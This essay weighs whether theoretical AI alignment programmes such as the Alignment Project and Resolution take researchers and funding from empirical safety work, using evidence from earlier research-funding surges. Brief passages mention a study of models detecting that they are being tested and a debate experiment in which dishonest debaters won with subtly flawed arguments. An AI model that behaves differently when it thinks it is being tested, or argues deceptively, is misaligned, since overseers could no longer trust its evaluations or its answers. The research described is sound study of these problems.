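The theorists who lost their jobs at MIRI had chosen alignment years earlier. The charge that speculative programmes take researchers away from empirical work is weaker if those programmes mostly recruit people who would never otherwise have entered AI safety. When an economist or a particle physicist who would have stayed in her own subject takes up alignment theory, empirical work loses no one, and it may gain if she or her students later run experiments.

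Speculative programmes that recruit from other subjects may still take people who could otherwise have done empirical safety work. Some recruits may have been about to enter AI safety anyway, and might have been open to empirical work. Others might have joined any well-funded programme that could use their skills, including an empirical one.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund of over £15 million with backing from other governments, companies and philanthropists. UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It organised the questions in its research agenda by discipline and suggested that readers go straight to their own. The call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, sought help from researchers "who may have never considered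 this topic before".

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* has eleven areas. Six are mainly mathematical, including cryptography, computational complexity and game theory, and one is cognitive science. The other four are largely empirical: interpretability, benchmarks, training methods and AI control, which aims to stop an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to. The project therefore tests whether outsiders will work on alignment, but only partly whether speculative agendas attract them.

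Many outsiders showed interest. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen. New partners raised the total funding to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, an average of £450,000 per project.

An application is weak evidence that someone wants to change fields. The first stage required only a statement of eligibility and an expression of interest, and researchers had six weeks between the launch and the deadline. That is long enough to see how their existing research might be relevant to alignment, but not to learn a new field, so many applicants probably proposed something close to what they were already doing.

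One funded project shows how this can happen. Eva Silverstein, a string theorist at Stanford, and her colleague Bruno De Luca had already developed a method of training neural networks. Standard methods produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of the many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein and De Luca designed theirs so that its behaviour follows a known probability distribution. With the grant, Silverstein and Surya Ganguli will test it on a larger scale and find out whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

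If Silverstein would have continued with this method without the grant, empirical safety work has lost nobody. But S, the value of the speculative work, should then include only what the grant added, such as the larger tests and the attention to alignment. The researchers will also examine whether a change to the model's design can speed up training and improve performance. Success could help companies build more powerful AI, so a newcomer's work on alignment may have some of the same drawbacks as capabilities work.

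### How many of the researchers were new

The award announcements allow a rough estimate. UK AISI describes three of the 60 projects to illustrate the range. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four Canadian ones. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes another two, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes one. The table sorts these ten projects by whether any of their leaders had previously worked on alignment or a closely related part of AI safety.

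| Leaders | Subject of the project | Earlier work on alignment or AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio | An AI system whose reasoning people can inspect | Yes |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping (machine learning) | How models detect that they are in a test | Yes |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli (physics) | A training method with more predictable results | Yes (Ganguli) |
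| Zhijing Jin (AI) | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents | Uncertain |
| Linglong Kong (statistics) | Whether further training can reliably correct bad behaviour | Uncertain |
| Bei Jiang (statistics) | The probability of very rare failures | Uncertain |
| Benjamin Van Roy (management science and engineering) | A mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous AI | Uncertain |
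| John Duchi (statistics), with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | What data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences | Uncertain |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (economics) | Rules, incentives and memory for AI systems | None apparent |
| Yonatan Kahn (physics) | Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | None apparent |

Two of the ten projects appear to have been led by people new to alignment. Another five are uncertain, so the number could be as high as seven. If the same proportions held across all 60 projects, newcomers would have led between 12 and 42 of them, or 27 if half of the uncertain leaders were new.

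Even that wide range may be wrong, because the ten are not a random sample. Universities tend to publicise their professors' grants, so the sample may contain too many academics and too few people from small safety organisations. If so, it overstates the share of newcomers.

A researcher's discipline is also a poor guide to whether they are new to the field. Ganguli has a background in physics, but Open Philanthropy had already supported his interpretability research through *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). But counting his project as experienced overlooks Silverstein, who may be new.

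How much a programme reduces empirical work can depend heavily on its share of newcomers. Suppose a programme has ten recruits, all with an r of 0.8 and a k of 0.25. Without the programme, each newcomer would have a 5% chance of doing empirical safety work, and each person already in the field a 50% chance. If seven of the ten are newcomers, empirical work falls by 1.11E a year, and four-fifths of that loss comes from the three already in the field. If only two are newcomers, it falls by 2.46E a year.

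Newcomers who later turn to experiments could more than make up for the smaller loss. After allowing for replacement, each would add 0.6E a year, so two of the seven would add 1.2E. In this example, a theoretical programme would increase empirical safety work if it permanently attracted enough outsiders and a minority of them went on to run experiments.

#### Outsiders who can do empirical work

Some of the projects are already close to empirical work. Jiang wants to estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in ordinary testing. Statisticians have standard tools for such problems, but Brooks reports that people who evaluate language models seldom use them. Kong plans to study whether corrective training can reliably safeguard AI systems already in use.

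These projects weaken one version of the defenders' argument, which is that outsiders need a speculative programme to give them a reason to enter the field. A statistician can already use her expertise to test language models. If a funder can attract outsiders like her to empirical work, it should compare a speculative programme with an empirical one that also recruits outsiders. Even if the speculative programme takes nobody from existing teams, it may be a less useful way to enlarge the field.

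Bergemann and Morris, economists who study how rules and information affect incentives, fit the defenders' argument better. Part of their project concerns "memory design", which relies on developers' ability to make an AI system forget, an option that designers of human institutions don't have. Two leading economic theorists would probably be less useful on a team of engineers who run experiments, and they might refuse such a job.

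### From a grant to a lasting move

A professor can accept a grant for alignment research without changing the direction of her career. She may add one project to several others and return to her old subject when the grant ends. The Canadian awards are worth $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The medical researchers Myers studied had much larger grants, and even they may have returned to their earlier topics within five years.

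People whom the announcements don't name will also do much of the work. The grant to the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen pays for five researchers to work full time for two years. A professor of economics who wins a similar grant might hire a student who would otherwise have studied auctions, or one who had been planning to join an interpretability team. Even if the professor is new to alignment, hiring the second student would take someone away from empirical work. So the estimate of newcomers among project leaders can't be used for everyone the programme pays.

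Newcomers also need help from people who know the field. UK AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a sponsor, who spent four weeks helping to improve the proposal. If each of the 101 applicants took up two hours of a sponsor's time a week, the total would be about 800 hours, or nearly half a year of one person's work. Winners can also discuss their research with the institute's alignment staff. This support makes outsiders more likely to choose relevant problems, but some of the people who give it could otherwise be running experiments.

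A second grant became less certain during 2026. UK AISI had planned to open another round that summer. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The team that ran the project also lost several members to Resolution, including Geoffrey Irving.

Resolution, which wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, plans instead to hire experienced researchers and to avoid people so early in their careers that they need a lot of mentoring. Its founders admit that this could worsen the shortage of experienced researchers and reduce opportunities for younger ones. If most of its recruits already work on AI safety, Resolution will mainly move people around within the field, and the critics' objection will apply to it more strongly than to the Alignment Project.

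However, Daniel Murfet, one of Resolution's founders, is among the best examples of a lasting move into the field from outside. He gave up a tenured job in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Singular learning theory uses the kind of geometry he already knew, so he could apply his training to alignment. Timaeus has since applied the theory to models with billions of parameters, which means that a speculative agenda drew in a mathematician who now leads partly empirical work. Defenders of speculative programmes need cases like this, but one example doesn't show how often they occur.

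Tracking the 41 shortlisted applicants whom UK AISI turned down could help show whether the Alignment Project changed what people worked on. If most of them did the same research with other funding, the winners would probably have done so too, and the project enlarged the field less than its list of awards suggests. If most went back to economics or physics, the winners probably would not have done their research without the grants. The comparison would be imperfect because reviewers presumably rejected the weaker proposals.

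### Other disciplines and MATS

The British agency ARIA funds formal verification through Safeguarded AI, a programme with a budget of £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reports that nine British teams are developing mathematical and computational methods for one part of the programme, and that Oxford researchers lead two of the projects.

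Academic experts in formal verification already have plenty of work outside AI safety, such as checking computer chips, aircraft software and cryptographic code. Without a speculative programme, many of them would be more likely to do that work than to test language models, which suggests that recruiting them takes little away from empirical safety work. But a verification expert may also be an excellent software engineer, so r could be high for one who did want an empirical job.

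The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship, now called Principles of Intelligence, recruits from a wider range of subjects. It pairs researchers from fields such as biology, philosophy and physics with mentors in AI safety. A fellow who has spent years studying ant colonies is unlikely to have been considering interpretability research instead. But a fellow may have decided to leave biology for AI safety before applying, in which case the fellowship influenced which agenda they joined rather than whether they entered the field.

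Neuroscientists have more than one route into AI. The Alignment Project has cognitive science among its research areas, and its advisers include Marcelo Mattar, who studies psychology and neural science at New York University. An experimental neuroscientist who records from the brains of mice would probably stay in neuroscience if nobody funded brain-based safety research. But a computational neuroscientist, who builds computer models of the brain, has skills that AI companies want. Demis Hassabis, for example, took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before he co-founded DeepMind. For computational neuroscientists, both d and c (the chance of otherwise doing capabilities work) may be well above zero.

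MATS mainly trains people for empirical work, and most of its entrants are earlier in their careers than the professors who won Alignment Project grants. They have to seek out an AI safety programme and compete for a place, so they are usually already interested in the field. Someone on its theory track is therefore more likely to have considered empirical safety work than an economist who answered a call addressed to economists. Giving a student a theory place at MATS may take more away from empirical work than giving a theory grant to an established researcher from outside the field, even if the student is less accomplished.

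Both speculative and empirical programmes bring new people into the field, and many of those who join empirical ones are engineers. Speculative programmes may also attract people who aren't drawn to experimental work, such as pure mathematicians.

### Mathematicians in 2026

For a pure mathematician, the obvious alternative to agent foundations used to be a university career. Such a career became less secure in 2026, when AI systems began to prove and disprove important conjectures. In May, for instance, OpenAI announced a disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points can be the same distance apart.

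Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal that July. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students because he feared that a conventional project would prepare them for a career that might not exist. He was also spending less time on mathematics and more on AI safety. He thinks mathematicians could help explain how systems of AI agents behave, and could prove that they won't act in unintended ways.

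Shortly after winning the medal, Tsimerman announced that he would leave the university to work on safety at OpenAI. According to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize*, he regards AI safety as the most important question of our time and thinks a machine-learning laboratory is the best place for him to work on it. Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, thought the move a poor use of his talent and compared it to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager".

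Critics can cite Tsimerman as a brilliant pure mathematician who took a safety job at an AI company instead of joining a theoretical group. But what he wants mathematicians to prove is closer to formal verification than to testing models, so his job may turn out to be partly theoretical. That would be unusual. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the leading AI companies had been somewhat dismissive of theory and now said they wanted to do it, but had still not built large theory teams. He blamed their culture and history. They had learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work, he said, and found it hard to think in any other way. Few mathematicians who want to do alignment theory can therefore expect to do it at one of these companies.

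Tsimerman is also unusual because he had thought about the danger before he moved. In 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways that AI could kill most or all of humanity. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, an academic mathematician reports that other leading researchers were joining OpenAI without having considered such risks for even five minutes, and that many more would soon follow. The post gives no figures, and some of them may have taken jobs that do little to speed up AI. Still, if the post is broadly right, a mathematician who turns down a place in a speculative programme is now more likely than before to do capabilities work.

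The change affects both the loss to empirical work and the benefit from averting capabilities work. Suppose a few years ago a mathematician had a 5% chance of otherwise doing empirical safety work and a 5% chance of doing capabilities work. If r was 0.5 and k was 0.4, as for the earlier mathematician, recruiting them took 0.015E a year from empirical work. Suppose the chances are now 15% and 30%, because universities are hiring fewer mathematicians and AI companies are hiring more. The loss to empirical work has tripled to 0.045E, but the benefit from averted capabilities work has risen from 0.05h to 0.3h, where h is the net harm done by a year of such work. If h is more than 0.12E, the case for recruiting the mathematician is stronger than it was.

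That benefit depends on whether the programme itself keeps the mathematician out of capabilities work. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argues that persuading academics not to join the leading companies would be much easier than turning them into alignment researchers. The writer had apparently convinced about 20 people, through conversations and a recommended book, that the chance of an AI catastrophe was above 5%, but already knew them well and doubted that the approach would work as well on strangers.

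If such conversations are enough to keep mathematicians away from AI companies, a speculative programme is not needed for that purpose. One participant in the discussion replied that people accept a positive suggestion more easily than advice about what not to do. Another said that people find it hard to admit a danger is real when they have no way to respond to it. A programme that offers mathematicians a useful job might therefore work when a warning does not, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

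One participant in the discussion did not want more recruits, arguing that the people with the best strategic judgement entered the field early. On this view, average judgement falls as the field grows, and newcomers may do harm without realising it. The mathematician who started the discussion was not convinced, arguing that organisations often work well when many technical specialists defer to a few people with good judgement. That arrangement would require newcomers to join teams with experienced leaders, who are already scarce.

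Mathematicians also need problems they can work on. MIRI tried to supply some between about 2012 and 2014, when it described alignment as more of a mathematical problem than a programming one. But Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI theorist, wrote in the 2026 discussion that he did not think anyone could point newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. Another participant thought many problems in agent foundations were too vague or too hard, and a working mathematician agreed.

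A project called Math for AI Safety is another attempt to bring mathematicians into the field. It began as a survey paper. While its creator was writing the paper, Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of open problems, which he organised into eight research agendas and published for others to work on. Mathematicians can try these problems without leaving their jobs, so at first the project takes almost nothing away from empirical work. But it would keep people out of capabilities work only if it led to paid positions before an AI company made them an offer.

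## Whether new programmes in other sciences took scientists from existing work

Nobody has tracked enough alignment researchers to measure how many people a new programme takes from existing work. Economists have studied the question in much larger fields, after governments suddenly increased funding for research on weapons, energy or infectious disease. They call it crowding out when a new programme draws people or money from existing work instead of adding to the total.

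### Why new money does not always buy more research

If we ignore equipment, spending on research is the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. Romer (2001) points out in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* that a government that spends 20% more could therefore get 20% more researchers at the same pay, or the same number at 20% higher pay. The result depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of researchers grows when their pay rises by 1%.

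Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and their employers have a fixed budget of $10 million, enough to pay each of them $100,000. A funder then starts a new $2 million programme.

| | Nobody new can join (elasticity 0) | Some people join if pay rises (elasticity 1) | Plenty of people will join at current pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $120,000 | $109,500 | $100,000 |
| Researchers in the new programme | 16.7 | 18.3 | 20 |
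| Researchers in existing work | 83.3 | 91.3 | 100 |
| All researchers | 100 | 109.5 | 120 |

If the supply of researchers is fixed, the programme bids up pay, and existing work loses one researcher for every one the programme hires. If the elasticity of supply is 1, existing work loses about one for every two hired. If enough qualified people are waiting to join, it loses none. Existing employers could keep more of their staff by raising more money, but if supply is fixed, that would push pay even higher and leave the new programme with fewer people.

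This loss corresponds to d × (1 − k) in the formula for a single recruit, because it accounts for both the people existing work loses and those who replace them. A study of a whole field can therefore measure diversion and replacement together, but it usually reveals little about r, the quality of the work the recruits would have done.

The supply of scientists tends to become more elastic over time, as students finish their training and foreign researchers arrive. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in natural science and engineering in 1986 and 19,000 in 1995. By Romer's figures, people who were not US citizens accounted for about 4,500 of the extra 6,500.

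### Defence research and scientists' pay

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that higher pay does little to increase the supply of American scientists. He compared government research spending with scientists' pay in a national survey of workers. During the defence build-up between 1980 and 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimate that this increased physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%.

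After a 6.2% rise in physicists' salaries, a private laboratory with a fixed salary budget could afford about 6% fewer physicists, even if it did no defence work. Goolsbee concluded that government funding crowds out private research in this way, and that the usual estimates of the effects of research policy may be 30% to 50% too high.

Postrel writes in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, got no such pay rises. This suggests that a new programme competes mainly with employers who want the same skills. If so, an agent foundations group would have little effect on the market for machine-learning engineers.

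Goolsbee inferred the loss of private research from evidence about pay. Economists who looked at private research directly have found that it grew. Draca (2013), in *Technological Impacts of the 1980s US Defense Build-Up*, examined military contracts with publicly traded companies from 1966 to 2003. He used changes in what the Pentagon was buying, mostly in the 1980s, to estimate the effect of winning more work. Companies that received more military spending produced more patents and invested more in research.

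*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) compared industries across many rich countries and also used data on individual firms. According to ITIF (2019), an American technology think tank, it found that a 10% increase in public spending on defence research raised private research spending by 4.3%.

These results don't necessarily contradict Goolsbee's, since private spending also includes pay. If researchers' pay rose by 2% at the same time, companies spending 4.3% more would get about 2.3% more research. If pay rose by 5%, they would get slightly less than before. A company that wins a military contract may also expand by hiring engineers from companies without one.

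A new programme can also make existing work more productive, which would give other funders a reason to expand that work. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) note in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that public money for basic research could attract more applied research if the two complement each other, but that at some point they compete for the same budget. Alignment theory and experiments could have the same relationship. Theory might attract people to empirical work if it gives experimenters something worth testing, but not if nobody can test it.

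### Energy research and the projects it replaced

A company that expands its research on solar power can hire new people or move staff from other projects. Popp and Newell (2009), in *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, first looked at research spending by American industries between 1973 and 1997. They found no sign that growth in energy research drew research money away from industries that did little of it, such as food and textiles. The results for industries that did a lot of energy research were ambiguous, partly because the figures for each industry had gaps.

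Popp and Newell then used patents as a proxy for research effort at 31 companies that worked on alternative energy. In their fullest model, each extra alternative-energy patent was associated with about one fewer patent of another kind. Estimates from some other versions were too uncertain to rule out no loss. For 13 companies in the car industry, they found no clear effect.

Popp and Newell also examined what research the companies had given up. At 12 oil refiners, refining made up a smaller share of patents in years when alternative energy made up a larger one, with a correlation of −0.70. This is partly because the shares have to add up to 100%, but Popp and Newell thought that research on refining and drilling was the most likely to have been displaced, which anyone who wanted to reduce fossil fuel use would have welcomed.

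In the 2009 version of their paper, Popp and Newell suspected that some companies had dropped good projects because they were short of money, since companies patented more after their sales rose. In the published version (2012), they concluded instead that companies were moving effort towards more profitable research, and that a shortage of funds did not explain the fall in other patents.

An alignment organisation might likewise move someone from experiments to theory because it had learned that the experiments weren't very useful. Empirical work would lose a researcher, but the value of the lost work, E, would be low. But energy companies could use the price of oil to judge which research was becoming more profitable, and alignment organisations have no comparable signal.

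The 31 companies held only 11% of alternative-energy patents. Nearly two-thirds of the organisations with such a patent had just one, and many were probably too small to have other projects to cut. Most speculative alignment programmes are also separate organisations. They could take people from empirical teams at other organisations, and a comparison of projects within one company would not measure that loss.

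### American mathematicians after the Soviet collapse

When the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematics gained researchers without a matching increase in jobs. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after 1992, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Many specialised in subjects where Soviet mathematics was strong, such as partial differential equations. In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) used publication records to study how American mathematicians responded. They divided mathematics into the ten fields most popular in the Soviet Union and 63 others.

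Before the influx, Americans who had begun their careers in one of the ten Soviet-style fields wrote 30% to 35% of their later papers outside those fields. By 2005 the share was about half. Their chance of switching rose by about 12 percentage points compared with Americans who had begun in other fields. Mathematicians in other countries also moved away from the Soviet-style fields, though less strongly, so changing fashions may explain part of the shift. Borjas and Doran compared the countries and estimated that the influx alone would have raised the American switching rate by about 7.5 points.

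New researchers avoided the crowded fields too. The share of Americans whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field fell from 32% before 1992 to 25% afterwards. But the most productive 1% of established mathematicians hardly moved. Borjas and Doran think these mathematicians gained enough from their new colleagues' ideas to make up for the extra competition.

Switching also became slower. Among mathematicians who had started in a Soviet-style field, the average wait before a first paper outside those fields grew from 2.3 years to 5.1. They may have needed time to learn new techniques while many others were making the same move, or those who switched may have been mathematicians who were already struggling to publish. Borjas and Doran could not tell which explanation was right.

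Most newcomers to AI safety have joined empirical work. If that work becomes crowded, some researchers may move to theory, where they face less competition. A speculative programme that hired them would then set empirical work back less than their experience suggests, because each additional researcher contributes less in a crowded field.

The mathematicians could change fields without changing jobs, though, which is much easier than moving from a theoretical institute to an engineering team. Borjas and Doran also warn that universities may respond differently from a competitive market because they have tenured posts and limited demand for staff. An AI company that finds several good applicants can create more jobs, so newcomers do not necessarily displace existing staff.

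### The dispute over biodefence

A dispute among American microbiologists closely resembles the one over speculative alignment. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that autumn, the US government rapidly expanded research on diseases that terrorists might spread. The biodefence budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the NIH, rose from $42 million in 2001 to about $1.7 billion in 2005.

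In March 2005, *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni*, in which Altman, Bassler and colleagues protested to the then director of the NIH. The 758 signatories complained of "a massive efflux of funding, institutions, and investigators" from other research on microbes. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, all of them had received NIH grants in the field or served on committees that awarded them, so they knew the field well, but many also competed for its funding.

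Their evidence was a count of grants before and after the policy change. The last column of the table adjusts for the different lengths of the two periods.

| Subject of the grants | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microbes that were a biodefence priority | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Model microbes outside biodefence | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |
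| Other disease-causing microbes | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |

NIAID replied in its *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that the second period was eight months shorter than the first, which exaggerated the decline. It also objected that the signatories had counted grants from only four review committees, although between 21 and 30 committees handled its grants on how bacteria work. And it said they had searched a database of abstracts in which, for example, some grants mentioned "plague" without studying the plague microbe.

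NIAID mainly argued that the money was new. The government had decided to spend it on biodefence, and would have given it to another department if the NIH had not received it. NIAID's non-biodefence budget also rose by 52% between 2000 and 2005. Biodefence funds paid for some research that the signatories considered important for public health, including work on tuberculosis and salmonella.

But research outside biodefence may have grown more slowly than the budget. NIAID's spending on ordinary project grants outside biodefence rose by 40% over those five years, while the number of grants rose by only 3.5%, from 3,168 to an estimated 3,280. The average grant therefore cost about 35% more. The extra money may have paid for larger teams as well as higher salaries and prices.

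The number of these grants rose to 3,478 in 2003 and then fell. NIAID blamed the fall on rising costs and a budget that had nearly stopped growing. This is plausible, because the whole NIH budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then stayed roughly flat. Freeman and Van Reenen found that this surge and slowdown caused substantial problems for researchers. Scientists submit more proposals when grants become larger and more numerous, then submit even more when awards become scarce, to improve their chances, and this overloads the reviewers. Microbiologists might therefore have had trouble getting grants in 2005 even without biodefence.

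Neither side counted how many people had moved. When asked whether researchers were leaving other subjects for biodefence, NIAID did not deny it, but replied that biodefence offered experienced researchers "additional opportunities" and that all of them were still adding to knowledge of infectious disease. NIAID's totals also included work on HIV and the immune system, so they could have grown while bacteriology outside biodefence shrank. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that 77 of the NIH's own scientists joined the criticism.

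NIAID has the better case about money, since the NIH would probably not have received these funds for anything else. The signatories may still have been right that the grants drew scientists away from other work, because a bacteriologist who accepts a large anthrax grant has less time for other bacteria, whoever provides the money. Someone would have had to follow individual scientists and their students to find out.

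### How AI safety compares

NIAID's biodefence programme cost about $1.7 billion in 2005, compared with £27 million in total for the Alignment Project. Such large programmes can indicate when new funding is likely to draw scientists away from existing work, but we can't use them to estimate how many alignment researchers a small programme diverts.

Fast growth makes crowding out more likely, because a programme that needs staff immediately has to hire people who are already trained. In a column also called *Where does energy R&D come from?*, Popp recommended steady increases in funding over sudden surges because steady increases give new researchers more incentive to train. Resolution plans to hire 40 to 80 people within two years, which is fast for such a small field. But if technical AI safety keeps growing at McAleese's estimated 21% a year, it will add about 290 people in that time. Even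 if Resolution hired 80 people from empirical teams, those teams would probably still grow, though they might lose some of their most experienced staff.

Training time limits how quickly a field can replace the people it loses. Good software engineers can retrain for empirical safety work much faster than students can become physicists, so the supply of people who can run experiments looks fairly elastic. The supply of people who can lead a team is much less elastic, because people need years to gain the necessary experience even if salaries rise.

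The pay of American engineers in the 1980s suggests that the risk also depends on how similar the skills are. A programme in singular learning theory should take more people from experiments per hire than one in decision theory, because its skills are closer to those used in experiments.

Crowding out is less likely when total funding grows. Much of the Alignment Project's budget, like the biodefence money, might not otherwise have gone to existing safety groups. Resolution's $160 million came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that could have spent it on experiments instead. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have done that, empirical work lost the money as well as any staff who left for Resolution.

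## Competition for money, computing power and experienced staff

A speculative programme can hold back empirical safety work even if none of its theorists would otherwise have run experiments. It needs money, founders, managers and mentors, and it may also need engineers and computing power. Empirical teams need all of these too, and most of these resources lose less value than specialists do when they move from one kind of work to another. For example, an interpretability team with no use for a logician could still use the money that pays the logician's salary.

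The formula for one recruit leaves out money. For a whole programme, the yearly loss to empirical work through the budget is roughly

p × (M / q) × E

where M is the budget, p is the share of it that funders would otherwise have spent on empirical work, and q is what they would have to spend to get one more typical year of that work. Suppose ten theorists cost $3 million a year, and funders would have spent half of that on experiments. If an extra year of empirical work costs $500,000, the loss is 3E. That is five times the 0.6E that empirical work would lose from the recruitment of ten of the mathematicians in the earlier example. But if good experimenters are so scarce that funders have to spend $5 million to gain one more year of their work, the loss through the budget is only 0.3E. The size of the loss therefore depends on whether the field is short of money or short of people.

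### Resolution's mixed programme

Resolution, which launched in 2026 under the name Sequent, needs more money, computing power and experienced staff than any earlier speculative programme. Three of its seven founders came from UK AISI, including Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and four came from Timaeus. The founders think AI far more capable than people may arrive within a few years. They doubt that experiments at AI companies will provide good reason to be confident that such a system will be safe before it is trained. They know of no approach that is likely to succeed alone, so Resolution plans to pursue several at once, hoping that one success would be enough to raise confidence.

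One of its subjects is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Theorists can study whether honest argument is the best strategy, while experimenters test whether training produces honest debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours about an early experiment at OpenAI in which people debated physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Dishonest debaters could win with long arguments that contained a flaw neither side could locate. This problem is easy to describe mathematically, but nobody has a good solution. Unlike theorists of logical probability, theorists who work on it have a use for engineers and experimenters.

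According to Resolution, the $160 million from Coefficient Giving consists of a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs. Its target is 40 to 80 staff. At an average of $500,000 each per year, 60 staff, the middle of that range, would cost $30 million a year, so the base alone would pay for them for about three and a half years.

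The founders considered joining an AI company instead, but decided against it partly because they think safety research at these companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They also wanted to be free to raise the alarm if they found only obstacles. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving blames the narrowness on culture, groupthink and the companies' natural focus on work that requires access to their best models. If he is right, one more experimenter at an AI company adds less than critics assume, because many colleagues are already trying similar ideas.

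Irving has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so he knows the companies well, but he also has a rival organisation to promote. He told 80,000 Hours that the companies' plans all rely on some combination of training a model's character, using AI to help supervise AI, and close monitoring, but that they have chosen quite different methods for character training and safeguards. Someone who counts each method as a separate bet would find more variety than he does.

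### The institute that Irving left

Irving left UK AISI to move back to California for family reasons, and said he would stay on as an adviser. The institute would probably have lost most of his time even if nobody had funded Resolution. To judge how his new job affects empirical safety work, we should therefore compare it with the job he would otherwise have taken in California. By the end he was spending only about a fifth of his advisory time on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams, so the institute lost a general scientific adviser more than an experimenter.

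He invited experienced research directors to "come and do my job". In October 2026 the AI Security Institute was still asking possible research directors to express interest. It also wanted someone to lead a workstream on risks from AI agents, which it listed under alignment. It was seeking researchers or engineers for its alignment red team, which looks for failures in models. MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* describes Robert Kirk as the team's acting lead. Alignment work has evidently continued, but the institute was short of senior people to do it.

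Resolution may not be the main reason. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that the institute also changed its director that August, when the interim director returned to an earlier job at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. The institute doesn't explain on the website of *The Alignment Project* why it dropped its plan for a second round in 2026, so we can't attribute that to the departures either.

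### Whether money is scarce

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and what Manifund expects them to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
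| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | About $32 million | About $138 million |
| Total | About $570 million | About $1.85 billion |

The totals are rough because many of the figures are guesses and some funders give through other funders. They cover policy and training as well as technical research, but not what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

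Resolution's grant equals about 9% of the 2026 total. By McAleese's count, speculative researchers made up only about 2% of the technical field in 2025, so theory may now use a larger share of the money than of the people. This comparison exaggerates theory's share of the money, because Resolution will also run experiments and will probably spend the grant over several years. The grant is still very large. In all of 2024, the funder committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

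Empirical groups have grown at the same time. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which runs experiments on controlling AI systems. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces commitments to another research group. Coefficient Giving's spending in this area should rise by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026, an increase four times the size of the whole grant to Resolution. Coefficient Giving could therefore fund Resolution and still give far more to experiments than in 2025.

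Coefficient Giving also says that it will keep refusing many proposals, including good ones, to save money for its most important bets. Without Resolution, it might have kept part of the $160 million for later years. Empirical work could still lose some of that future funding, but Coefficient Giving expects money to be less useful to organisations in two years than it is now.

#### What the funders say limits them

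Coefficient Giving says its staff's time is the main limit on what it can achieve, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, makes the same argument in more detail. He writes that when his organisation hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. If a strong candidate turns down an offer, the organisation often hires nobody, so the chance that someone else would fill a good grantmaker's place may be close to zero.

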